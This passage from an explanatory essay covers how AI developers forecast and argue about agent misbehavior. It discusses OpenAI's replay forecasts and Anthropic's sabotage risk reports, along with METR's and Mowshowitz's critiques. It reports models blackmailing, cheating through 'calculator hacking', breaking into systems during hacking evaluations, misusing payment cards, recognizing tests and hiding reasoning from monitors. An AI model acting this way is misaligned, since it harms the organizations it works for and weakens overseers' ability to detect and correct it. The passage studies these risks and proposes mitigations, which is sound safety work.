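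This approach estimates P without separating it into shares and rates, so nobody has to decide which explanation of misbehavior is right, as long as people use the new model much as they used the old one.

Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. In 13 comparisons where the rate changed by at least half, the replays correctly predicted 12 times whether it would rise or fall. A set of deliberately difficult prompts, which OpenAI normally uses for such tests, did so seven times. The model suspected it was being tested about as often in the replayed conversations as in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests.

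The replays did less well against a simple forecast that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, they were more accurate than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories and no better on average. They had an advantage mainly where the rate changed substantially, which is also where a developer most needs a warning.

Their largest error was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the test environment and the real one. They estimate that if the environments had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

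The study's main weakness as evidence about blackmail and sabotage by agents is its choice of conversations. It left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It also replayed only one reply at a time, while the blackmailing agents had to read several emails first. Agents are the hardest to test this way because their behavior depends on files, websites and other systems that may have changed since the original run. Simulating those systems showed promise in the researchers' early tests.

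Even a perfect simulation can miss rare behavior. The researchers aimed to detect any new kind of misconduct that occurred in at least about 0.003% of replies, the same bound that the rule of three gives when 100,000 replies contain no misconduct. The dramatic scenario in the example above leads to blackmail in 0.00009% of runs, so even 1.3 million runs would contain only about one case. Replays are therefore better suited to studying ordinary obstacles, and staged scenarios are still needed for situations that almost never arise.

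Outside evaluators generally cannot see private conversations, so OpenAI tested whether public collections of chats could be used instead. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from one collection, WildChat, were weaker but still informative.

### How Anthropic argues that the risk is low

Developers also have to judge risks for which they have no measured rate. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) summarizes the company's first full attempt to do so, which focused on Claude Opus 4. It assigns a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk to the model acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. This rating concerns disasters such as a model corrupting safety research or copying itself out of the company's control, so it would not change even if a model misused purchasing cards every day.

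Anthropic (2025) relies on the claims that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks and could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks during them. It also relies on the claim that Opus 4 was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions, although the model might still do clearly misaligned things in "rare isolated contexts".

Anthropic had to reconcile the last claim with the blackmail results. It argued that in such unusual cases the model takes its goals largely from the context, and that these cases do not reveal a broader, coherent aim. The evidence came from more than a dozen kinds of tests, hundreds of hours of conversations between staff and models, and monitoring of the model in use. Earlier Claude models had also behaved after release much as expected from their tests. The company admitted that it had probably not found every worrying behavior,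 since acts like blackmail are rare and hard to provoke. It could not agree on a numerical probability of catastrophe.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low but found parts of the argument overconfident. METR thought a model might pursue a bad goal or recognize a test almost by instinct, without writing down any reasoning that a monitor could catch.

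METR also questioned an exercise in which Anthropic deliberately trained flawed models and checked whether auditors could find the flaws. The auditors succeeded, but METR thought the flaws were so common and easy to trigger that this revealed little about whether auditors could find rarer ones. It recommended that Anthropic collect and document incidents more thoroughly, since otherwise the company's failure to find any would not be very convincing. METR agreed with the conclusion partly because the model's abilities were limited, and that reason weakens as models improve.

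By April 2026 Anthropic had a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) splits the risk into the chance that the model attempts something harmful and the chance that the attempt succeeds, and rates the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic had seen the model take concerning steps to get around obstacles, but did not think this significantly raised the risk of serious harm. It relied less than before on its experience with earlier models because the jump in ability was larger.

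In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low", a change it later attributed to greater uncertainty after the incidents in hacking evaluations. The August report also covered Model 2, an unreleased system somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability. Two of the three claims from 2025 had been about what the model could not do.

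### The argument under each explanation

The August report separates "pervasive" misalignment, which appears across a broad range of inputs, from "context-dependent" misalignment, which has a trigger so narrow that training and tests can miss it. This is close to the distinction between broad and narrow traits. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that a severe pervasive flaw has gone undetected. It also rates the expected harm from context-dependent flaws as low, but with less confidence.

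That difference in confidence makes sense. Suppose a monitor catches one in ten bad acts over a million runs. It will catch about 1,000 cases if a broad trait leads to misconduct in 1% of runs, but most likely none if a narrow trigger leads to it in one run in a million. A clean record is strong evidence against a broad trait, unless the model hides its conduct or can tell when someone is watching. METR's objections concern those two exceptions.

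For a narrow trait, the argument also depends on the trigger seldom coinciding with a chance to do great harm. Anthropic acknowledged this in the April update, where it expected such coincidences to be "rare, but possible". If the trigger arises in one run in a million and an opportunity for great harm arises independently in one run in 1,000, the two coincide in one run in a billion.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the trigger for misconduct is unrelated to the opportunity for it. The trigger could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, or its having enough leverage to gain a lot. If the trigger arises only when the model has such an opportunity, the two coincide once in a million runs, a thousand times as often as if they were unrelated. Mowshowitz therefore thinks context-dependent misalignment may be no safer than pervasive misalignment, and perhaps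 more dangerous. He also asks how confident Anthropic can be that it would notice serious misconduct, since it discovered its own models' break-ins only after events at OpenAI prompted a review of old records.

Anthropic's argument is most persuasive if the situational explanation is correct, because a model that takes its goals from unusual contexts should be harmless in ordinary ones. But the argument then depends on the pressures staying rare. Past use is a good guide only if future agents work under similar conditions, and companies are giving agents longer tasks and less supervision. If each run lasts ten times as long, an agent will meet roughly ten times as many obstacles per run, so the risk per run could rise even if the model stayed the same. A risk report that relies on this explanation should include how often agents meet each kind of pressure and how fast that is changing.

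The hacking incidents are a problem for the argument under all three explanations, because obstacles set off most of them, and obstacles are common and undramatic. The incidents did not cause a catastrophe, so they don't refute the ratings, but they suggest that "rare isolated contexts" is the wrong description of the situations in which later models misbehave.

### Changing the work or changing the model

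If situational pressure causes most of the misbehavior, an organization should start with the agent's working conditions. It can give the agent a command for abandoning an impossible task, a person to raise objections with, and clear rules about which systems and accounts it may use. It should also tell the agent when to consult people, since such instructions had a large effect in the experiments by Järviniemi and colleagues. These changes are cheap, and an organization such as a hospital can make them without the developer's help, but somebody has to anticipate each kind of pressure.

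If a broad trait causes the misbehavior, the model will still have that trait in the next workplace, even if the first one is changed. The developer then needs to change the training and check the result in situations very different from the training examples. The most promising methods so far teach a model the reasons for good conduct and reward it for admitting that it cannot finish a task. An organization that buys the model can't do this training and testing itself, but it can ask the developer how many different kinds of situations the tests covered.

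When a narrow trait causes the misbehavior, evaluators first have to find out what triggers it. The organization can then keep the trigger out of the agent's work while the developer trains the model on a wide range of situations that contain it. Training only on near-copies of a known failure may improve the test score without much improving the model's behavior elsewhere, as seems to have happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

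In the invented example, suppose better working conditions prevent 90% of the incidents caused by obstacles. The total falls from 60 per million runs to about 15. If better training instead halves every rate, the total falls to 30. With both, it falls to about 8. Training could be more effective than better conditions under different assumptions, but an organization that is unsure of the cause does better with both, as long as each has some effect of its own.

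Restricting the agent's access reduces the harm from misbehavior whatever its cause, because a failed attempt does less damage. The hospital could refer every declined payment to a named member of staff and store the other cards where the agent can't reach them. It should also record each failed payment and what the agent does next. After a few thousand cases, it would have a measured rate of misbehavior for its own agent.
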